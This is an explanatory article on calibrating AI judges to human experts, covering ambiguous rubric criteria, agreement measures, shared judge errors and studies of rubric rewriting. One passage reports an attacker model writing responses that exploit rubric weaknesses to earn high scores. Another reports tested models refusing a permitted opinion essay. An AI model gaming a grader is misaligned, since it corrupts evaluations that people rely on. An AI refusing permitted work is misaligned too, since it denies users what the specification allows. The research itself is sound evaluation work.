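# Calibrating AI judges with human experts

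## What an AI judge does and why its criteria are ambiguous

An AI judge is a large language model that grades work such as a chatbot's reply or a student's exam answer against written criteria. Each criterion is one requirement, graded as met or unmet or given a score. The criteria and the scoring instructions make up the rubric. Developers and teachers use AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which compare a text's wording with that of a reference answer, do not measure qualities such as coherence.

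An AI judge is useful only if its grades can substitute for those of competent people. Calibrating a judge means changing it, or correcting its scores, until its grades match those of chosen experts. Much of the difficulty is that many criteria have more than one reasonable reading. If the judge applies a different reading from the experts, its grades will differ from theirs, however capable the underlying model is.

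### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes a judge as a function with four inputs: the work, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. The type can be pointwise (one piece of work at a time), pairwise (which of two is better) or listwise (rank them all). The main output is a grade, which may be a score, a label or a ranking. Some judges also explain the grade, and some suggest improvements to the work. Results from one type of evaluation do not always match results from another. For example, a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the lower-scoring answer when it compares the two side by side.

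In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to grade answers from a university operating systems course. The prompt contained a question, a rubric and one graded example, in which a student had found the right memory address but the wrong value. The example included an explanation (two points off for the value), a score of 3 and a stated confidence of 90%. The model then had to grade a new answer in the same format. Graded examples like this one show the model how strictly to apply the rubric, which the rubric's wording may leave unclear.

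### Where people use judges

Product teams use AI judges to test chatbots and other systems before and after release. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments. Researchers also use judges to compare models. A large example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and a single model, GPT-4.1, does the grading.

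AI judges also provide feedback for training models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model critiques outputs against a list of general principles, doing part of the work of human raters. Misreading a criterion does more damage in training than in testing, because the model being trained learns to satisfy the misreading.

Schools and universities are the fourth setting. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade law exams, Nagl (2026) finds enough evidence to use AI judges to give practice feedback and to assist examiners, but not to replace them when the grade counts for credit. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties are due to apply from December 2027.

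### Four sources of ambiguity

Suppose a user asks a health chatbot about a stomach ache, and the chatbot replies "see a doctor if it gets worse". An AI judge must decide whether this reply meets the rubric's criterion "tells the user when to seek medical care".

The example is invented, but criteria like this are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. Enough of the criteria were about seeking care or referring someone to it that the study ran a separate analysis without them.

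One cause of ambiguity is an undefined term. "When" can mean a time, as in "within 24 hours", or a condition, as in "if you develop a fever". The reply states a condition but no time, so it fails under the first meaning and may pass under the second. A similar problem arose when *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested models on HealthBench conversations in which the need for emergency care depends on facts the user has not given. The study's original definition of that category required a model to seek the missing risk factors before deciding. HealthBench's wider definition also accepts a reply that sets out what to do in each case, so a reply that gives only conditional advice meets HealthBench's definition but not the study's.

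A criterion can also lack a threshold. Even if everyone agrees that "when" means a condition, the criterion leaves open how specific that condition must be. "If it gets worse" covers anything from slightly more discomfort to collapse, while "if your temperature passes 39°C or you vomit blood" is far more specific. Many possible replies fall between the two, and the criterion sets no point at which a fail becomes a pass. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) follows philosophers of language in distinguishing ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms such as "tall", which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. Defining a term removes its ambiguity but may leave it vague.

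*Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 grading judgements by the wording of the criterion. Criteria that called for critical analysis produced disagreement in 27.9% of judgements, compared with about 21.5% overall and 14–15% for criteria about enumeration or depth. Criteria with a numerical threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%, so adding a number may not prevent disagreement, but that figure rests on only 30 judgements. The comparison also does not show that rewording a criterion would reduce disagreement.

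Criteria can also conflict with each other. Suppose the stomach-ache rubric had a second criterion, "uses no more than 40 words". A reply that lists five warning signs and a time limit would fully meet the care criterion but break the word limit, while the short reply would stay within the limit but say less. Two graders can agree on every criterion and still not know which reply is better, because the rubric doesn't include a rule for weighing one criterion against the other.

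*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two travel options and mentions the cost; reply B selects one option and stays within 12 words. Each reply meets two criteria and fails the two that the other meets. If A's criteria carry a weight of 0.35 each and B's carry 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings. Under the definition the paper adopts, a rubric supports a winner only when every weighting it permits favours the same reply, so here it supports neither. Six open-weight models, with any reasoning modes turned off, received exact criterion scores and an instruction to withhold a verdict on conflicts, but they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases.

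The last source is a difference in values, which more medical knowledge would not resolve. Two doctors may agree on what "when" means and how specific a warning has to be for a given purpose, and still want different things from the chatbot. One would accept many needless appointments to avoid missing a single case of appendicitis, while the other gives more weight to crowded clinics and the worry that warnings cause.

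Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the principles that developers use to train models involve value judgments. They cite an experiment in which several judge models applied such principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counts as "humanity's benefit". They interpret this disagreement as a sign that reasonable people differ on the question. That is plausible for such a broad phrase, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was conflicting values or an undefined term.

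The four sources look alike from the outside because each leads two graders to give different grades. For this reason, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls a rule consequentially ambiguous when people who apply it to concrete situations reach opposite conclusions, each on a defensible reading, whether or not the rule sounds vague. Similarly, an ambiguous case is a piece of work whose grade depends on which reasonable reading of a criterion the grader uses.

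*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 under the same rubric. All three agreed that the candidate had reached the right result. The candidate had argued the good-faith exception correctly but hadn't cited the section of the law that contains it. The examiner who gave the 1 thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable, while the other two treated it as a minor fault. Three AI judges gave scores in between. We can't tell from the scores whether the examiners disagreed because "usable reasoning" was undefined or because they had different values about how much formal citation should matter in a lawyer.

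Asking graders for more than a single score helps distinguish a grader's uncertainty from disagreement between graders. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) has each person mark a range on the scale. A wide range means the grader is unsure where the work belongs, as when a doctor places the stomach-ache reply anywhere from "poor" to "acceptable". If the ranges are narrow but far apart, the graders are sure and disagree, like two doctors who are certain of opposite grades.

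### What an expert's answer can settle

An undefined term is the easiest ambiguity to deal with. If the expert says that a condition counts as "when", that answer applies to every later reply, as long as the expert speaks for whoever wrote the rubric or for settled practice in the profession.

When a criterion lacks a threshold, an expert can rule on individual cases, and those rulings help locate it. For example, an expert might rule that "if it gets worse" is too vague and "if the pain lasts more than a day" is specific enough. That narrows the dispute to cases between the two, some of which will remain disputed. The rulings may also change, because people tend to revise their criteria as they grade, an effect called criteria drift.

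An expert can also resolve a conflict between criteria by ranking or weighting them, but this adds a premise to the rubric. Pan and colleagues ask evaluators to declare that premise. They also point out that a judge may agree with the human grader on a case that the written rubric does not decide. High agreement therefore does not prove that the rubric is complete.

When equally qualified experts disagree because their values differ, their answers record their preferences, and someone responsible for the system has to choose. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in 2026, gives the example of reviewers who split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first. She considers this a matter of business policy that should not be settled by a majority vote among hired annotators. The same holds for the stomach ache. A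 physician can estimate how many serious cases a looser warning would miss, but the organisation responsible for the chatbot has to decide how many needless visits it would accept to prevent one missed case. It may also decide to accept both grades. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) starts from the premise that an item can have several correct ratings, so a test that forces one answer per item can favour the wrong judge.

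### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration, as defined above, means that the judge gives the grades the experts would give. In statistics and machine learning, the word usually means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the grades it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct.

A judge can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. If it matches the experts on 60% of replies and reports 60% confidence each time, its confidence is accurate but its grading is poor. Another judge may match them on 95% of replies but be overconfident because it reports 100% confidence in every grade. *Confidence calibration* is the clearer name for the statistical sense, and it matters most when people use a judge's confidence to decide which cases to check. "Calibrated" has other meanings too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*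 (2025) calls judges poorly calibrated because their scores bunch near the top of the scale.

Calibration to experts is much older than AI. Exam boards have long trained human markers on shared sample scripts, and Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) describes how this works in England, where Ofqual regulates exams. Senior examiners first meet to mark a selection of real scripts, agree the "true" score for each, and revise the mark scheme to reflect what students wrote. The other examiners then mark practice scripts, comparing marks after each one until the team converges. Many must also pass a further set of approval scripts before live marking. Most boards allow a tolerance, typically up to 6% of the marks and sometimes zero in maths, because examiners can legitimately differ in their professional judgement.

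Later guidance, Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020), warns that a marker can reach the right mark for the wrong reasons and will then mark other scripts incorrectly. Markers in training should therefore see the reasons behind the agreed mark even when their own mark was correct. The warning applies directly to AI judges.

Most of the method for calibrating an AI judge has a counterpart in the training of human graders. Practice scripts correspond to the cases used to adjust the judge, and approval scripts to held-out cases, which experts have graded and which are used only to test it. Human grading also gives a sense of how much agreement to expect. Nagl reports that 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point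 scale. Task-specific rubrics and training narrow such gaps, but graders still differ in severity and read the same criterion differently.

### Measuring agreement

Expert agreement is how closely a judge's grades match those of experts. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same grade. Suppose that an expert and a judge each grade 100 replies on the medical-care criterion:

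| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails, so percent agreement is 80%. Much of this would happen anyway. Both pass 80% of replies, and two graders who did so at random would both pass 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of them and both fail 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. Chance agreement is thus 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get beyond that point:

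κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two graders here disagree on 20% of replies, which is 62.5% of the 32% expected by chance. They also recommend looking at each grade separately. Both graders passed 70 replies, out of an average of 80 passes each, so agreement on passes is 87.5%. Agreement on fails is 10 out of an average of 20, or 50%. The judge passed half of the replies that the expert failed, and these are the more worrying errors for a health chatbot.

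Kappa depends heavily on how the grades are divided between passes and fails. If the same two graders had agreed on 40 passes and 40 fails, with the same 20 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. *PRBench* (2025) found similar values on 101 professional reasoning tasks, where its two best judges reached about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.589 with each other.

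When nearly all grades are the same, kappa can be misleadingly low. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports ratings of legal summaries in which the scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Almost every rating fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the agreement observed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa for this reason.

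Percent agreement alone can also mislead. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, and found that agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap, however, arises because their percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, which makes little sense on a scale from 1 to 5. Quadratic weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The credit is 1 minus the ratio of the squared distance between the two scores to the largest possible squared distance. On a five-point scale, a one-point miss gets 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, a two-point miss gets 0.75, and a four-point miss gets nothing. The kappa formula uses these credits to calculate both observed and chance agreement. With only pass and fail, the result is the same as Cohen's kappa. Quadratic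 weights tend to give higher values than linear weights, which reduce the credit by the same amount for each point of distance. *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy*, a medical imaging study, used linear weights to avoid blurring the differences between its raters.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applies it to scores from 1 to 5, defines it as:

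α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of graders, with missing grades and with ordered scales. It calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled grades, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own pass rate. For the 100 replies above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa, because the expert and the judge pass equally many. Researchers often use alpha to measure inter-judge agreement, which is how closely several AI judges match one another. Judges that share a misreading will score well on it even if experts disagree with them.

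A single figure for a whole rubric can also hide a bad criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa averaged 0.66 across the judges but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria, such as whether the reply failed to refer the user to care.

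## Finding ambiguous criteria, and why judges cannot settle them alone

A rubric can contain dozens of criteria, and experts have little time, so a developer needs to know which criteria are worth asking them about. Graders may disagree on real cases even when a criterion looks precise, so reading the rubric closely does not reliably reveal which criteria are ambiguous. The developer can instead run AI judges on a sample of work and look for criteria on which the judges disagree with each other, a judge changes its verdict when it grades the same work again, or a judge disagrees with an expert. Each of these signals can have causes other than an unclear criterion. If all the judges misread a criterion in the same way, only the comparison with an expert can reveal it.

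### When judges disagree with each other

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) decide whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Each judge received the full specification, the user's request and the response. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders and corrects for chance, was 0.42. The requests were deliberately hard, each forcing a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

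The researchers read the cases of disagreement and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. The o3 judge passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. In another, a model described a simplified version of how banks assess loan risk. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this as educational material, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. These disagreements show that the specification doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate, or whether an educational example needs a disclaimer.

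Judges can also disagree because one is stricter or less capable than another, even if the criterion is clear. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with about 36% for each of the other two. But strictness does not explain all of the disagreement, because no judge was always the harsher one in the cases that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that whether a judge tended to read constitution-style rules broadly or narrowly depended on both the model and the rule. Adding guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced disagreement across the panel, which suggests that some of it came from the wording.

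Disagreement is therefore a reasonable place to start looking, but agreement does not show that a criterion is unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that all of the OpenAI models they tested for writing responses refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. Someone who looked only for disagreement between the models would have missed this case.

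### When one judge changes its verdict

Running the same judge several times on the same work is cheaper than assembling a panel. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three independent verdicts for each combination of prompt, response and criterion. On medical questions, any two runs agreed 94.6% of the time, and all three agreed 91.9% of the time. Agreement between runs was lower, at 90.5%, on criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses passed. These criteria are not necessarily ambiguous, because some responses may pass a clear criterion while others fail it.

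A verdict that changes between runs mainly shows that the case is close to the judge's own dividing line. Repeated runs cannot reveal a judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time. How often verdicts change also depends on the model and its settings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had several judges score the same news summaries three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores in 2.2% of the comparisons between runs, and GPT-6 Luna in 24.6%. Haiku ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so its stability is weak evidence that the rubric was clear.

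Rubrics that give the most stable verdicts within a judge can produce the least agreement between judges. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured both for rubrics from six methods, using pairs of responses that people had compared. Auto-Rubric's rubrics had the most stable verdicts, with the preferred response changing between runs 13.9% of the time, but the lowest agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32). AgentEval's rubrics had the highest agreement between judges (0.58), but the preferred response changed about twice as often. One possible explanation is that each judge consistently applied its own reading of the Auto-Rubric criteria. But those criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

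Roy and colleagues also reworded each rubric without changing its meaning and checked whether the judge still ranked responses in the same order. If the order changes, the judge is reacting to the wording, and the criterion probably needs to be stated more explicitly. Even if the order stays the same, the judge may be misinterpreting the criterion.

### When a judge departs from an expert

Suppose five judges all accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as telling the user when to seek care, but a physician fails it because it gives no time limit. The judges agree and may repeat their verdicts on every run, so only the physician's grade shows that something is wrong.

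Apart from cost, the drawback is that a single mismatch has many possible causes. The judge may have read the criterion differently, lacked the medical knowledge to apply it, or written a correct explanation and then given the wrong verdict. The expert may also have made a slip. Experts disagree with each other too, so whether a judge matches the expert can depend on which expert the developer asked. A match can also mislead, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, as Ofqual says human markers can.

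A consistent direction in the mismatches is more informative than any single mismatch. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human graders on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks. The humans gave a positive verdict 47.1% of the time, and the judges between 55.6% and 62.9%. Comparing the judges only with one another would have shown a spread of about seven points, but not that every judge was too lenient by the human standard.

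### Misreadings that all judges share

Judges' shared errors matter because they do not show up as disagreement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine models missed the majority human label on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models were unanimous on 319 items and gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those (9.1%), all of which a search for disagreement would have missed. Some of these errors are debatable, because the 100 people were split on many items.

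A formula from survey statistics translates such overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. In Kohli's test r was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find by looking for disagreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with trusted labels. Each judge picked the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes therefore carried as much information as 1.4 independent votes, and they made the same error together 7.7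 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

Using judges from different companies did not help much, because frontier models from different providers shared errors about as strongly as models from one provider. Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to identify shared mistakes. Their test used preferences between responses, and Kohli's used logical relations between sentences, so neither shows how many of the shared errors came from misreading a criterion.

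Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, come closer to that question, because they measured agreement separately for each criterion. One of their two benchmarks contains answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people rated each of the 1,182 answers they used. Five judges scored the same answers. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person:

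| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, judges agree with each other about as well as people do, but their agreement with people is only 58% and 66% of the level that people reach with each other. The first column alone is therefore not enough to show that the judges are as good as human raters. For task quality, which concerns constraints that a rater can verify, judges' agreement with people is 88% of the human level.

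The geometry in the title comes from treating each rater's scores as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows equals the correlation between the scores, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues measured each judge and one held-out person against the average of the other two people's scores. On linguistic acceptability, the judges' mean angle from that average was 75.4°, compared with 64.4° for the held-out person.

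Averaging several judges narrows the angle because it cancels their individual errors, but it doesn't remove the errors they share. The researchers extrapolated from panels of one to five judges and estimate that, on hallucinations, an unlimited number of similar judges would still be 66.5° away. This misses the human figure by less than one degree, so the claim that no panel could reach it is weak. On task quality, an average of two judges was enough to match a person. The study also had only one verifiable criterion, and the gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

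### A test of rewriting criteria without experts

If disagreement among judges shows where a rubric is unclear, a model could perhaps rewrite those parts until the judges agree, with no need to consult an expert. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting the disputed parts raises agreement among judges more than rewriting other parts does, and whether any gain brings the judges' judgments closer to people's.

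They used three datasets that already had human grades:

- SummEval: 400 summaries of news articles, which three experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities such as coherence.
- HealthBench: 1,000 cases in which physicians had decided whether a reply in a medical conversation met a criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat: 360 replies in conversations about a topic, which three annotators rated on six qualities.

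The panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim used 20% of the material to find and rewrite disputed clauses and the other 80% for the test.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first splits each rubric into sub-criteria. HealthBench's 34 existing categories of criteria stayed as they were, and the total came to 75 sub-criteria. Each judge then marks every sub-criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for each piece of work and gives a short reason. Five judges form ten pairs, and the disagreement rate is the share of pairs with different verdicts. If three judges pass a summary on a sub-criterion and two fail it, six of the ten pairs differ.

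The procedure selects the sub-criteria with the highest rates, up to five for each quality and never more than half of the total. The editor rewrites each one once, using the cases that divided the judges and the reasons the judges gave. It also attaches examples of a pass and a fail if there are cases on which all five judges agreed. The editor never sees a human grade. A further step was planned to replace some sub-criteria with simple computer checks, but the editor found no sub-criteria that suited the available checks.

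Any edit that adds detail or examples might raise agreement. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor follow the same instructions to rewrite 23 randomly chosen clauses outside the disputed set, matching the 23 disputed clauses rewritten in the other version. The judges also graded with the original rubric, an undirected rewrite, a plain list of the sub-criteria and a published grading method. The study made 129,770 requests to the judges in total.

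Before grading began, the researchers chose nine main comparisons, three for each dataset. The table shows the change after rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. The researchers measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with people with a different measure for each dataset. For SummEval they used Kendall's tau, which is higher the more often the judges and the experts put two summaries in the same order. For HealthBench they used macro F1, which combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria, and for USR they used a rank correlation.

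| Dataset | Judges with each other, compared with original rubric | Judges with each other, compared with control | Judges with people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

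On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. In the control it stayed almost unchanged at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses, not from editing alone. Agreement with the experts, which started at 0.50, did not detectably change. The interval includes both a small loss and a small gain, but a gain of more than about 0.02 looks unlikely.

The other two datasets gave null results. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero, and the increase on USR was too small. The interval for the fall in human agreement on HealthBench excluded zero, but one such result in nine comparisons can easily arise by chance, and the fall was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.155).

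Rewriting the disputed clauses may have left the judges agreeing less with people than rewriting the other clauses, which was the control. Agreement was lower than in the control by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, although the SummEval one only just does. The rewriting also did not make every judge more consistent. On SummEval, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed their scores less often between runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed theirs more often.

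Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from these results. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases, and none of the five came with examples, so a real effect could have been too diluted to detect. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, and the dataset is small. The judges ran at or near their lowest reasoning settings, and a panel that reasons at length might resolve some disputes differently. Three of the five judges and the editor are Claude models, which may favour rewrites that those judges read in the same way.

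Han and Kim registered their plan in their own version-control system, not with an outside registry. They later changed some details, including one of the judges, though they report doing so before they ran the evaluation or looked at its human grades. They tried only one editor and one round of edits, and they did not test whether human agreement was equivalent before and after the edits. The SummEval result is good evidence that judges can come to agree more with each other without getting closer to experts, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

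### Why the judges did not move closer to the experts

Han and Kim explain that disagreement among judges shows where they read a clause differently, but not which reading the human annotators held. An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts has to pick a reading, and all the judges may then adopt it even if it is wrong.

The stomach-ache reply shows how this can happen. Suppose three of five judges accept a condition as telling the user "when" to seek care, and two require a time limit. To settle the split, the editor adds "a condition is sufficient" to the criterion, and all five judges now pass the reply. The number of judges who agree with the physicians who wrote the rubric rises from three to five if the physicians also meant that a condition is enough, but falls from two to none if they wanted a time limit. In both cases, the judges all agree with each other. Over many clauses,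 these gains and losses could cancel out, which would fit the SummEval result, although the study did not check each rewrite against the annotators' reading.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related problem in law. A court that asks a language model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term assumes that there is one correct answer. A human judge would normally compare competing definitions, weigh the policy consequences and justify the choice. A more capable model would not solve the problem, because the court would still be treating a choice as a fact to look up. The same problem arises when an editor model rewrites a vague criterion, however clear the new wording is.

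Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the annotators' original instructions to decide how to resolve them.

### Removing disputed criteria or using human preferences

Another option is to drop disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* does this with a score for how consistently judges can apply each criterion:

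score = (1 + cases on which all judges agree) / (2 + all cases)

Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of cases keeps the score away from the extremes when there are few cases. At the strictest setting that Chen and colleagues tested, a criterion must score at least 0.80 to stay in the rubric. If three judges agree on nine out of ten cases, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays, but with eight agreements it scores 0.75 and is removed. The method needs at least three judges, and it brought no additional gain on HealthBench, where only two were available.

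On JudgmentBench, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human grades from 0.604 to 0.743, without using any human grades to choose the criteria. Filtering removes hard criteria from the test, so agreement can rise even if the judges grade every remaining criterion as before. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Han and Kim's result, because rewriting keeps the criterion and tries to change how judges apply it.

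Removing criteria that judges dispute leaves a rubric that covers less. On one set of financial tasks, the strictest filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. If a health rubric lost "tells the user when to seek medical care" because judges disputed it, the remaining grades might be more consistent, but they would no longer measure something that matters to patients. A criterion's score also tracked agreement with human grades less closely than agreement with AI grades. The correlation was above 0.55 on two sets of financial tasks with reference grades from AI models, but only 0.127 on JudgmentBench, which used human grades. Chen and colleagues accept that consistent grading is necessary but does not guarantee that experts would endorse a criterion.

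*PReMISE* starts with pairs of responses for which people have said which one they prefer. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two responses, and the procedure groups thousands of these differences into a rubric of about 20 reusable criteria. The first version favours criteria that often distinguish the two responses, but some of these have little to do with quality. For example, length may differ in many pairs even though people prefer the longer response only about half the time. A repair step therefore keeps only criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher.

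Roy and colleagues tested the rubrics on 3,000 new pairs from each of four collections. Averaged over three judges and two prompt formats, the judge chose the same response as people in 68.6% of pairs after the repair, up from 65.0% before it. In their separate reliability test, alpha between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499. The judges therefore moved closer to people but agreed slightly less with one another, the reverse of the SummEval result. The gain was modest, and the smallest judge did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

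*PReMISE* also repairs criteria by rewriting them to make it harder for responses that violate their purpose to earn high scores. An attacker model wrote such responses, and another model checked whether they were real violations. The rewriting reduced the rate of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no change in alpha (0.531 to 0.519) or in agreement with human preferences. A serious weakness in a rubric can thus shrink or grow while judges agree about as much as before, and a developer who monitors only their agreement would not notice.

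Preferences are cheaper to collect than expert rulings, but they carry less information about any one criterion. A person who prefers a reply with a time limit may like the time limit, the tone or the length, so the choice does not show whether that person thinks a condition is enough to meet the criterion. Asking them is the most direct way to find out.

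## How a judge questions an expert

GradeHITL is a grading system that sends a human expert questions about a rubric and uses the answers to add rules to it. Li, Chu and colleagues describe it in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) and test it on teachers' short answers to questions about teaching mathematics. GradeHITL builds on GradeOpt, an earlier system by many of the same researchers, which revises a rubric without asking anyone. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much an expert's answers add.

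### Revising a rubric without asking

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) describes GradeOpt, in which GPT-4o plays three roles. As grader, it scores answers that people have already scored. As reflector, it examines the answers it scored wrongly and proposes reasons for the errors. As refiner, it turns those reasons into extra rules. The refiner can edit only these rules. The question, the key concept and the scoring criteria stay as the experts wrote them, because even a small change could distort the scoring the experts intended.

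Teachers answered a question about what a student probably understood about how an object's height relates to the length of its shadow. One teacher answered that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The human score was 2 out of 2, but the grader gave 1 because the answer cited no evidence from the student's work. The reflector judged that mentioning those conditions was enough for full marks, and the refiner added this as a rule.

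The new rule reproduces the human score, but the reflector had to guess why the raters gave it. It guessed that they valued the explanation of the conditions, but they may instead have been generous to a borderline answer. If the guess is wrong, the rule will give too many marks to other answers that mention the sun. An expert could say which reason was right.

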